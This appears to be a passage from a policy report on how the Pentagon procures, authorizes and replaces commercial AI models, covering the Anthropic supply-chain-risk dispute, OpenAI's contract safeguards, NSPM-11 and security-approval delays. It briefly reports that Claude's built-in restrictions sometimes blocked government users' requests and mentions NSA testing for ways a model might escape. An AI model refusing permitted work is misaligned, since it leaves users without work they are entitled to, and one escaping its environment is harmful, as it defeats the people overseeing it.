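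Funding can become the slow step again when a pilot ends. The CDAO could pay for four $2 million prototypes from research funds already in its budget. Using a model across the department for years costs far more, and that money usually comes through a program of record, the route the Pentagon chose for the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting. An office that skipped the two-year budget cycle for its prototype may therefore have to go through it to keep using the model.

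Pentagon buyers have begun to use contracts to shorten the later stages. Vincent (2026) reported in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* that officials unveiled a plan in September 2026 for a contract that would speed up security clearances for startups. This is a sensible target because, in the earlier hypothetical case, the company's clearance took longer than the contract, so cutting two months from it would bring the model to its users two months sooner.

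## What happens when lab and government disagree about use?

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Claude from all its systems, although no other large language model was publicly known to run on its classified networks. Moving the work to other companies' models took more than six months.

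### How the dispute unfolded

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser terms than the public one. The terms allowed users to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. These two prohibitions existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

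In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. Hegseth's January 9 strategy then made the any-lawful-use term department policy, which conflicted with Anthropic's limits.

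Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also raised the opposite possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining goods essential to national defense, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits.

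Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on March 3. The following morning, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here", but no deal followed. On March 6, according to the appeals court, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

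### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress requires challenges under one of them to be filed in the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act |
| Whose actions can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
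| Which actions count | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a system |
| Early ruling | March 26: court suspends the designation | April 8: court refuses to suspend it |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a risk and should have had a chance to respond before the penalties began. The government's own conduct weakened its case, because Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. But Lin accepted that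 the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked, and her rulings never required it to keep Claude.

The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the 2018 act more broadly. They held that a company can "manipulate" a product without bad intentions, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Both courts can therefore be right about the definitions. But the courts disagree about the reason for the exclusion. Katsas and Rao found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on regulating AI.

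Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 act covered deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. CCIA, a tech industry association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the ruling turns a defense against foreign spying into a way to pressure suppliers.

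The exclusion remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

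The D.C. Circuit ruled 200 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court but slow compared with the pace of AI. By then the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other models, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would have come too late to keep Claude in place.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues that the elected government should decide how the military fights, because voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's chief executive. It also argues that commanders need to know before an operation that their tools will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

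Michael's doubt came partly from a December 2025 meeting where, he reported, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. After the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, he also learned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had also stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked.

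Anthropic's side of the argument is that its developers have tested Claude more than anyone else and think it makes too many mistakes to choose whom to kill. The Pentagon had also accepted Anthropic's limits for two years, and in that time it gave the company a Top Secret clearance and praised its work. If the Pentagon no longer wanted Claude on those terms, it could buy another model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. On this view, the Pentagon had no need to declare Anthropic a security threat.

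The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic could control Claude after deployment. Michael warned in his memorandum supporting the designation that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic gave evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access it, change it or shut it off. The government offered no contrary evidence and later retreated from the claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose reasoning outsiders cannot fully inspect.

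Anthropic cannot alter the copy on a military server, but it trains the next one, which makes future versions a harder question. Katsas and Rao wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before approving it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why those tests would miss hidden biases. But tests show how a model behaves only in the situations that testers think to try.

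This worry grows as agencies install new models sooner. An agency that keeps one model for two years has to trust its vendor once, while one that installs every new version within 30 days, as Hegseth wants, has to trust the vendor or repeat its tests many times a year. This is true of any lab, so it is a better argument for careful testing than for excluding Anthropic in particular.

### What OpenAI accepted

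OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks on the night of February 27, hours after Hegseth's post. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the main wording, which allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. The wording also sets limits, but most of them refer to existing law and policy.

The weapons clause in OpenAI's Pentagon deal bars the department from letting the AI independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes that chief executive Sam Altman's public commitment to human responsibility for force closely followed existing Pentagon policy and was weaker than Anthropic's limit.

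The surveillance terms became stricter after the announcement. Altman faced a backlash inside and outside the company, according to Scientific American. On March 2, OpenAI published additional wording that prohibits intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

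OpenAI relies on four means of enforcement. It provides its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones, where it thinks a fully autonomous weapon would need them. It runs its own safety software, including programs called classifiers that detect forbidden uses. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. OpenAI can also end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

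OpenAI has looser limits on paper than Anthropic had, but more ways to notice when someone breaks them. These safeguards have weaknesses. A cloud model cannot fly a drone that has lost its connection, but Bloomberg Government points out that cloud networks can also run automated decision systems. Classifiers can miss violations. Ending the contract would be a drastic step, and since September it could also carry a legal risk. Henderson warned in her dissent that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own.

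OpenAI also says its contract refers to weapons and surveillance rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. That claim may soon matter, because Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The published clause cites the 2023 version of that directive by date but mentions "Department policy" without a date.

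The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which could not touch its deployed models, and then signed with OpenAI, even though OpenAI runs and updates software around its own. The most likely reason is the any-lawful-use term. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had offered to include some of Anthropic's wording on surveillance and autonomy, but that Anthropic thought the department could set those limits aside when it considered this necessary. OpenAI accepted more risk on the wording and relied on its technical controls.

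### NSPM-11's rules for vendors

On June 5, Trump turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, the penalty is termination of the contract.

A vendor can easily meet this rule if the agency runs a copy of the model on its own servers. The rule is harder to meet with a cloud service. If a lab updates a classifier and the model then rejects requests it used to answer, the lab has arguably modified the system. Agencies could approve some kinds of change in advance. Reviewing each change would give them more control but delay improvements, including security fixes.

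The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. The effect of this rule depends largely on how officials interpret "repeatedly". If a lab states its limits before signing and never changes them, officials might count that as limiting use once, or as doing so every time its model refuses a request. Labs will probably want to settle this early, which could lengthen the first negotiation but prevent a later break like Anthropic's.

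Horowitz questions how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. Nguyen says the policy settles who controls a system in use, but not whether the lab, the president, the courts or Congress decides which uses are acceptable. He wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. Such a law could also shorten conversion, because a new administration could not repeal it alone and a lab that trusted it would have less reason to negotiate the same limit in each contract.

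### How long the switch took

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost at once. On February 27, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. These agencies could act quickly because they did not wait for another model to replace Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services did not tell employees until March 2 to identify which of their tasks depended on Claude and what might replace it.

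The Pentagon kept using Claude while it moved its work off Anthropic. The 180 days ended on September 2. On September 10, Michael told reporters that the transition was about 90% complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved "months ago". He expected to finish the rest by the end of September, so the whole switch would take almost seven months.

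Michael's figure is a rough estimate from the official who led the talks with Anthropic, and it could refer to systems, users or tasks. Still, it is one of the few public measurements of how fast a military can change its main AI vendor. Conditions were unusually good in some ways, because the president had ordered the change, OpenAI and xAI already had Pentagon contracts, and Microsoft had obtained a Top Secret authorization for OpenAI's models a year earlier. But offices that still had Claude were under less pressure to switch quickly than offices with no model.

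Six months is also about the length of the lead over China that American experts described in August. The Pentagon did not lose that whole lead in the switch, because its staff had a model throughout. But for much of that time, engineers who could have been adding new abilities were restoring ones the department already had in February.

### Why replacing a model is slow

Suppose that an analyst uses Claude every morning to turn incoming reports into a table of ship movements, which another program then puts on a map. Engineers can install a different model in minutes. After the security review, she still has to do the following:

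1. She rewrites her instructions, because wording that worked well with Claude may confuse the new model.
2. She checks that the table has exactly the same format, or the mapping program will fail.
3. She runs the new model on old reports and compares the results with tables she knows to be correct.
4. She learns its typical mistakes, perhaps that it confuses ships with similar names.

None of this is difficult, but only someone who knows the task can do it, and an office may have dozens of tasks. People with the most elaborate methods lose the most. According to Scientific American, the transition would most affect these power users, who had learned Claude's weaknesses well enough to use its strengths well.

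The Pentagon's use of Claude was fairly simple in early 2026. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told the magazine it was more like a chatbot than an agent. Claude ran on top of existing software in only certain parts of the classified networks and had no connection to weapons. An agent that works through many programs by itself would probably take longer to replace, since each connection needs rebuilding and testing. Changing vendors will therefore tend to become harder as agencies do more with AI.

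Contractors had to switch as well. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced frozen partnerships, disrupted work and the cost of redesigning products for the Pentagon. Part of the trouble was that the rules were unclear. Hegseth's post seemed to forbid any business with Anthropic, but government lawyers later read the designation under § 3252 much more narrowly. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said it did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even as a tool for writing software for a Pentagon national security system. Companies that dropped Claude entirely may have done unnecessary work.

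Reports on the replacements are mixed. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He was passing on other people's opinions and had good reason to present the switch as a success. He was also comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with a version of Claude that the Pentagon was removing and had little reason to update.

Another official, who spoke anonymously to Vincent, was less happy with the government's tools. The official pays for Claude at home and can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not build agents, work inside an email inbox or connect to other software. Those missing connections may explain most of the gap, so the time saved does not show that Claude is the better model.

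### One vendor or several?

Michael now thinks the Pentagon was wrong to depend on a single model, regardless of the dispute. The leading lab can change within a month, and soldiers would have been stuck with that model if it had fallen behind. The department has since signed classified agreements with several more companies. Nguyen says NSPM-11 has the same aim, calling for agencies to bring in rival vendors quickly so that no single vendor can hold up the government.

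But each additional vendor needs its own contract, clearances and security reviews. If the analyst wants a backup model for her ship table, she has to repeat her checks on it, and check again whenever either vendor releases a new version. If nobody has tested the backup on her task, having it already approved will save her only part of the delay.

In a hypothetical case, an office has a 20% chance each year of losing its main vendor. Without a spare model, it loses six months of useful work when that happens, and with a tested spare it loses one month. The spare cuts the average loss from 1.2 months a year to 0.2, so it is worth having if it takes less than one month of work a year to maintain. A third model would save only about 0.2 months a year on average, because it matters only if the office loses both of the others, which has a 4% chance if the two losses are independent.

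A future demand from the Pentagon could lead to disputes with several labs at once, so the government may lose access to more than one. OpenAI says several other labs broadly share its red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. However, in 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted terms that Anthropic would not.

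For important tasks, a compromise of one main model and one tested spare seems sensible, while ordinary office work can use whatever is available. This would protect the Pentagon if a vendor falls behind or leaves, but it would not help when the best model belongs to a lab the Pentagon has excluded. In March, some federal officials saw Anthropic as a big reason for the American lead, and adding other vendors does not restore the military's access to Anthropic's share of that lead.

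## How long does it take to get a model onto secure networks?

After the Pentagon chose replacements for Claude, its security officials still had to approve them. In 2026, the two new vendors on GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work only, each waited seven to eight months between a public announcement and a working chatbot. A newer version of a model already on the portal took about two months. Classified networks have stricter requirements, but the Pentagon has published few dates for them.

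### Who signs

Labs mostly deliver models through cloud services, so officials have to approve the service and its computers as well as the model. A company that starts with civilian agencies and works its way up to Top Secret networks typically goes through these stages:

1. FedRAMP is the government-wide program for approving cloud services. Traditionally, the company hires an independent assessor to test its security, an official at a federal agency signs the authorization, and other agencies can then reuse the file.
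2. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, checks the extra requirements of an Impact Level. Its authorizing official signs a provisional authorization.
3. The office that will run the tool documents how it has set the tool up, who can use it and what data it will hold. The authorizing official responsible for that office signs the ATO.
4. An intelligence agency makes its own decision about Top Secret work, and one of its authorizing officials signs.

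FedRAMP has low, moderate and high levels, based on how much harm a breach could do. The high level has more than 400 security requirements, in areas such as encryption, activity logs and staff access. The Pentagon's Impact Levels (IL) add military requirements. IL5, GenAI.mil's level, covers sensitive unclassified data, and IL6 covers data up to Secret, as Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains. Officials also use the term IL7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

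DISA's approval is provisional because it covers the cloud service but not what a particular office does with it. Using an approved cloud still saves an office a lot of work. Suppose a tool must meet 400 requirements and the cloud already meets 300 of them. The office can rely on the cloud company's evidence for those 300 and has to prove only the other 100. If each requirement takes an engineer one day to prove, the office saves 300 days of work.

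The known durations often cover several steps at once. A FedRAMP authorization has often taken a year or more. In March 2025, the General Services Administration began a faster version, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated checks. Courtney estimates that an ATO in the military services takes three to six months or longer. Top Secret authorization for GPT-4 took just over eight months.

These times would be shorter if officials always accepted each other's approvals, a practice they call reciprocity. The Army, for example, blocked NIPRGPT, an experimental Air Force chatbot for unclassified work that about 700,000 people across the Pentagon used. It did so over concerns about cybersecurity and data governance, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* by SOAA, an advocacy group for special operations troops.

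An authorizing official has good reason to be cautious. If she accepts another office's tests and hackers get in, she has to answer for it, while most of the benefit of a quick approval goes to other people. Hegseth's strategy is meant to change this from above. His monthly board can waive some ATO requirements, and the law firm Holland & Knight expects faster reciprocity (*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*). But if a waived requirement was there for a good reason, the risk remains, and the office that runs the tool bears it.

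### Moving a model onto an isolated network

The Pentagon's main Secret network, SIPRNet, and the Top Secret network, JWICS, are separate from the public internet and from each other, so a model that normally runs in a commercial data center has to run entirely inside each network where it is used. Engineers carry in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. They scan the files for malicious code, load them onto chips inside the secure facility and check that the model works without contacting any outside service.

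Copying the weights is quick. Labs rarely publish the size of their models, but a model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take up one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over two hours.

The chips are a bigger problem. If each chip has 140 gigabytes of memory, the agency needs at least eight to hold one copy of this model, and more to serve many people at once. An agency that wants the model on unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks needs three separate sets of chips. It can't use idle chips on the Secret network to serve unclassified users, so it has to buy enough for each network's busiest hour.

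Updates have to cross the same barrier. A lab can correct a fault in its public service within hours because it controls the servers. On an isolated network, somebody has to bring in the corrected files, scan them and test them again. If OpenAI improves a safety classifier, the new version does not reach the isolated network until engineers bring it in.

Isolation also takes away features. CamoGPT, the Army's own chatbot, can process Secret information on SIPRNet but cannot access the web, as SOAA notes. An analyst who asks such a system about this morning's news gets nothing useful unless someone has already loaded the news onto the network. AI agents also lose their links to outside email, calendars and software libraries, which provide much of their usefulness.

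On unclassified networks, the loss depends more on the product. According to the Department of War, Gemini could ground its answers in Google Search when it launched on GenAI.mil. Vincent reported that ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT on the same portal, has an "Offline Search" feature that gives detailed citations and that staff can refresh as new information comes in. Both products have IL5 approval, so IL5 alone does not rule out web search.

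How a company separates its government customers from its other customers may also affect the delay. Google separates them with software inside its commercial cloud, while some competitors use physically separate data centers. Karen Dahut, the head of Google's public sector business, told reporters that this lets Google get its commercial software approved faster, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). She was promoting her company's product, but Gemini did get onto GenAI.mil well before its rivals. This advantage would not apply on SIPRNet, where Google also needs separate machines.

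### ChatGPT's 203 days

In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT Mil to go live in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). It went live on August 31, about eight weeks late and 203 days after the February 9 announcement in OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026).

The work itself began only in February, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Engineers had to build a separate version because the Pentagon does not allow its sensitive data on a commercial model. A former defense official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous". The team has to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask. While DISA builds this environment, the NSA looks for ways attackers might break in or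 the model might escape.

Nobody has published how many of the 203 days went to each task, or why the July date slipped. The wait is hard to blame on OpenAI's technology being new to the Pentagon's security officials, because Microsoft's OpenAI service already had approval for sensitive unclassified work by early February 2025. That approval did not cover ChatGPT Mil, because an authorization applies to a particular system and not to the model inside it. ChatGPT Mil had its own environment, accounts and features, so officials had to examine it separately.

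The model that went live was GPT-5.4 Terra, a person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent. Federal agencies had been able to use GPT-5.4 through Amazon's government cloud since early June, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*, so the model was at least two and a half months old when it went live. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-5.6, to the public on July 9. Pentagon staff started one version behind, 53 days after the public got the newer one. Vincent's source said GPT-5.6 Terra would follow "soon".

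ChatGPT Mil also opened with only chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, and the Department of War promised other features "sequenced over time". By adding features in stages, the Pentagon could open the service before it had tested everything. August 31 is therefore the date of a first, limited service, and the delay for the full product is longer than 203 days.

Grok took even longer. The Pentagon signed an agreement with xAI on December 22, 2025, and aimed to deploy Grok in early 2026, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* records Hegseth saying in January that Grok would "go live later this month". Grok went live on the same day as ChatGPT Mil, 252 days after the agreement and seven months after Hegseth's date. Two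 vendors with different technology finished on the same day, which suggests the delay had more to do with the Pentagon's process or launch plans than with either product.

### Can the Pentagon meet its 30-day target?

Holland & Knight notes that Hegseth's 30-day target covers future purchases, so it does not strictly apply to deals the Pentagon had already signed. It is still a useful standard for judging how fast the system works.

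The table gives the known dates for each family of models. The IL5 dates are for GenAI.mil, and a blank cell means there is no confirmed date.

| Model | First entry or update | Public release | First use at IL5 | First use on a classified network | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, through Microsoft | First entry | May 2024 | | Authorized January 2025, first use unknown | 8, to authorization |
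| GPT-5.4 Terra, in ChatGPT Mil | First entry | | August 2026 | | At least 2.5 |
| Claude, through Palantir | First entry | | | 2024 | |
| Gemini, when GenAI.mil opened | First entry | | December 2025 | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Update | February 2026 | April 2026 | | About 2 |
| Grok | First entry | | August 2026 | By September 2026 | |

Only three of the six rows have a lag, and one of those lags ends with an authorization. The other three rows lack one partly because the Pentagon often announces a product without specifying the version. For example, the Department of War named "Grok for Government" in August but did not say which Grok model it included. Without the version, outsiders can't check whether the Pentagon met its own target.

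Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best test of the 30-day target because Google was already on the portal and only had to update its model. Dahut said that GenAI.mil users got it "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers, nearly twice the target. However, some Pentagon users had a preview for several weeks before that, so they may have had the model within 30 days or close to it. The Pentagon added Gemini 3.0 Flash at about the same time (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*).

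The eight weeks are hard to reconcile with the anonymous official's claim in August that the Pentagon had integrated a Gemini model in four days. The process may have become faster after April, or the official may have been referring to a preview version or a different network. If four days is accurate and typical, the Pentagon can easily meet its target with a vendor it already uses.

For many other models, the deadline passes before the Pentagon's own officials can start work on them. Agencies often get OpenAI's models through the government clouds of Amazon and Microsoft. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced two of GPT-5.6's three versions for Amazon's government cloud on August 24, 46 days after public release. According to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026), all three, including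 Sol, the most powerful, were available in its government cloud around September 9, about 62 days after public release. An office that buys through either cloud still needs an authorization for its own system.

To meet the target, the companies and the government would have to start work before the public release. If Amazon's 46 days of work on GPT-5.6 had begun 30 days before the release, the model would have reached the government cloud 16 days after the release, leaving two weeks for the Pentagon's checks. The early access in Trump's June order could help, if the evaluators are allowed to share it with the people who prepare government networks.

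### What the Pentagon announced in May 2026

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. The first press release listed seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. Oracle joined the list a few hours later.

The eight agreements are with infrastructure companies as well as model developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly supply cloud computing, and Nvidia is best known for chips. Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, gives the Pentagon a supplier of open models. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks with Anthropic, told CNBC that he wanted "multiple different paths with open source and proprietary" models as well as companies that provide the infrastructure.

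Breaking Defense reported that the companies' AI now had approval for both levels, but DefenseScoop found it unclear whether all the companies had full authorization or whether some were still on a fast track to it. The Pentagon did not answer DefenseScoop's questions. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still finalizing the details. The Pentagon did not say when anyone could use the models. The announcement therefore looks more like permission to proceed than proof that eight services were working.

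In an agreement, a company commits to supply something on set terms. In an authorization, an official accepts the security risk of a particular system. A service is working when an analyst can log in and get an answer. These steps can be many months apart, and they don't always come in the same order. For example, Microsoft's OpenAI service had approvals for Secret and Top Secret work almost 15 months before Microsoft's May agreement.

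The agreement to add Grok to GenAI.mil came long before Grok was available there, and the gap misled people. In February, Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that GenAI.mil had added Grok just before Christmas, and Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Wants to Raw Dog the Latest AI Models* described tools from xAI as already on the platform. Both were more than six months early. Judging the Pentagon's speed by its press releases will make it look faster than it is.

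Some of the companies had working services on classified networks by early autumn. Maven users had tried ChatGPT and Grok by the time Michael spoke to reporters on September 10, 132 days after the May announcement. OpenAI had a head start because it had signed its own classified deal in February.

Later companies may have had an easier time because Anthropic went first. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop that Anthropic's arrival on classified networks "paved the way" for the others. This is plausible, since officials who have approved one language model already know what evidence to ask for and which parts of a secure network need changing. If so, later vendors of the same kind of model should avoid part of the delay that the first one faced.

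### Training a model on secrets

Retrieval-augmented generation lets an approved model draw on an agency's secret reports, but some people in the military also want to train the model itself on classified data.

In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, Brandon Stackpole, an Army program manager, describes how this could work. Engineers would first train a general model on unclassified military material so it learns the vocabulary and the format of a briefing. They would then move it to an isolated network and train it on selected classified documents, such as reports on a rival navy. Finally, analysts with clearances would correct and rank its answers, and engineers would use those rankings to train it further. Stackpole would still have the model look up and cite documents rather than answer from memory.

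Such a model could understand an ambiguous report better than one that sees only a few extracts. It might know that two code names refer to the same ship, even if no single document links them. AFCEA is an association for people who work in military communications and intelligence. In his essay, Stackpole is proposing an idea, not describing a Pentagon program with results, and he doesn't measure how much the extra training helps.

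Stackpole argues that an isolated network keeps secrets from leaking. Isolation addresses the risk of leaks to the internet, but not leaks between people on the same network. The Iraq analyst could still receive a detail from a secret source in China, and she may not realize where it came from.

A searchable library can leave out documents that a user isn't allowed to see, but training mixes what a model learns from all its documents into the same weights. Engineers have no reliable way to remove what a model learned from a single report. The cautious rule is that everyone who uses the model must have permission to see everything in its training data.

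An agency could instead train a separate model for each combination of permissions. If it has n restricted subjects and staff may have access to any combination of them, the number of models it might need is:

number of models = 2^n − 1

Five subjects could require 31 models, one for each combination of subjects, and ten could require 1,023. In practice, staff would have far fewer combinations, but each model would still need its own training, chips and tests. With retrieval, all staff can share one model, because the system filters the documents rather than the weights.

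Hegseth's push for data sharing makes the question more urgent. Under his strategy, the CDAO can order the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and an office that refuses must justify the refusal within seven days, according to Holland & Knight. Hegseth said the policy includes intelligence data, Air University reported. The rule works for people because an official can check each person's clearance and purpose, but a trained model has neither. Stackpole himself points out that an AI can't be "cleared" like a person.

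Special training also lengthens the update lag. When a lab releases a better model, the agency has to train it on secret documents and test it again. If a new version takes two months to reach the network and the extra training takes two more, the analyst waits four months. By then the lab may have released another version. The lab cannot shorten this wait by doing the work in its own offices, because a model with secrets in its weights has to stay on the classified network.

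For most offices, retrieval is therefore the better choice. It gives the analyst recent documents, limits her to those she has permission to see, and works with the next model on the day it arrives. Extra training makes more sense for a small group whose members all have the same access and do specialized work that a general model does badly, such as identifying submarines from sound recordings.

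### Is the checking worth the wait?

A slow check can prevent serious harm. One flaw in GenAI.mil could expose sensitive data from the whole department. On a classified network, a leak can do permanent damage, for example by revealing a source's name to a foreign spy agency. The NSA's search for ways in and out of the system addresses these dangers, and would be hard to do well in a few days.

Waiting also lets other people find a model's faults first, as researchers at Amazon did with Fable 5 within three days of its release. An agency that waits a month to install a new model benefits from the work of thousands of outsiders who have tried to break it, and it gives up little because models improve only slightly in that time.

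This is a good argument for a month of checking, but not for seven months. Much of what the officials examine is unrelated to how well the model works. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* notes that IL5 approval covers the environment and the information in it, not which model is more accurate or better suited to a task. An office that has waited 203 days for ChatGPT Mil still has to find out for itself whether the model makes mistakes in a supply table. Meanwhile, its staff use an older model with its own faults.

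The stakes also vary a great deal with how a model is used. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov/FCW that they do not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. Kahn told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon is "a world of paper", where much of the work is filling out forms and formatting talking points, and she called the expansion onto classified networks "long overdue". A wrong word in a travel form does little damage, so it makes sense to study a model's judgment less closely for that task than for choosing targets, while still protecting the data on the form carefully.

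Officials can save the most time by checking the environment and the model separately. Suppose that the environment takes five months to check, each model takes three weeks, and a vendor releases four versions a year. If officials repeat both checks for every version, one after the other, they need almost 23 months to check one year's releases and fall further behind every year. If they check the environment only once, they need about eight months in the first year and less than three in each later year. The difference between ChatGPT's 203 days and Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight weeks fits this pattern, although the two cases also differ in other ways.

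This works only while the new version does the same kind of thing as the old one. An agent that runs programs and changes files can do damage that a chatbot can't, even in the same environment. Nextgov/FCW reported that by April 2026, Pentagon staff had built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, all authorized for IL5 data. Officials can hardly have examined each one, so their approval must rest mainly on the tool that staff use to build them. This is fast, but an agent can start working on sensitive data before anyone in security has checked what it does. A new version that only writes better summaries could safely be approved in days, but one that gains the ability to act should get a closer review, even if the Pentagon has already approved its vendor.

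## Who is cleared and skilled enough to do the work?

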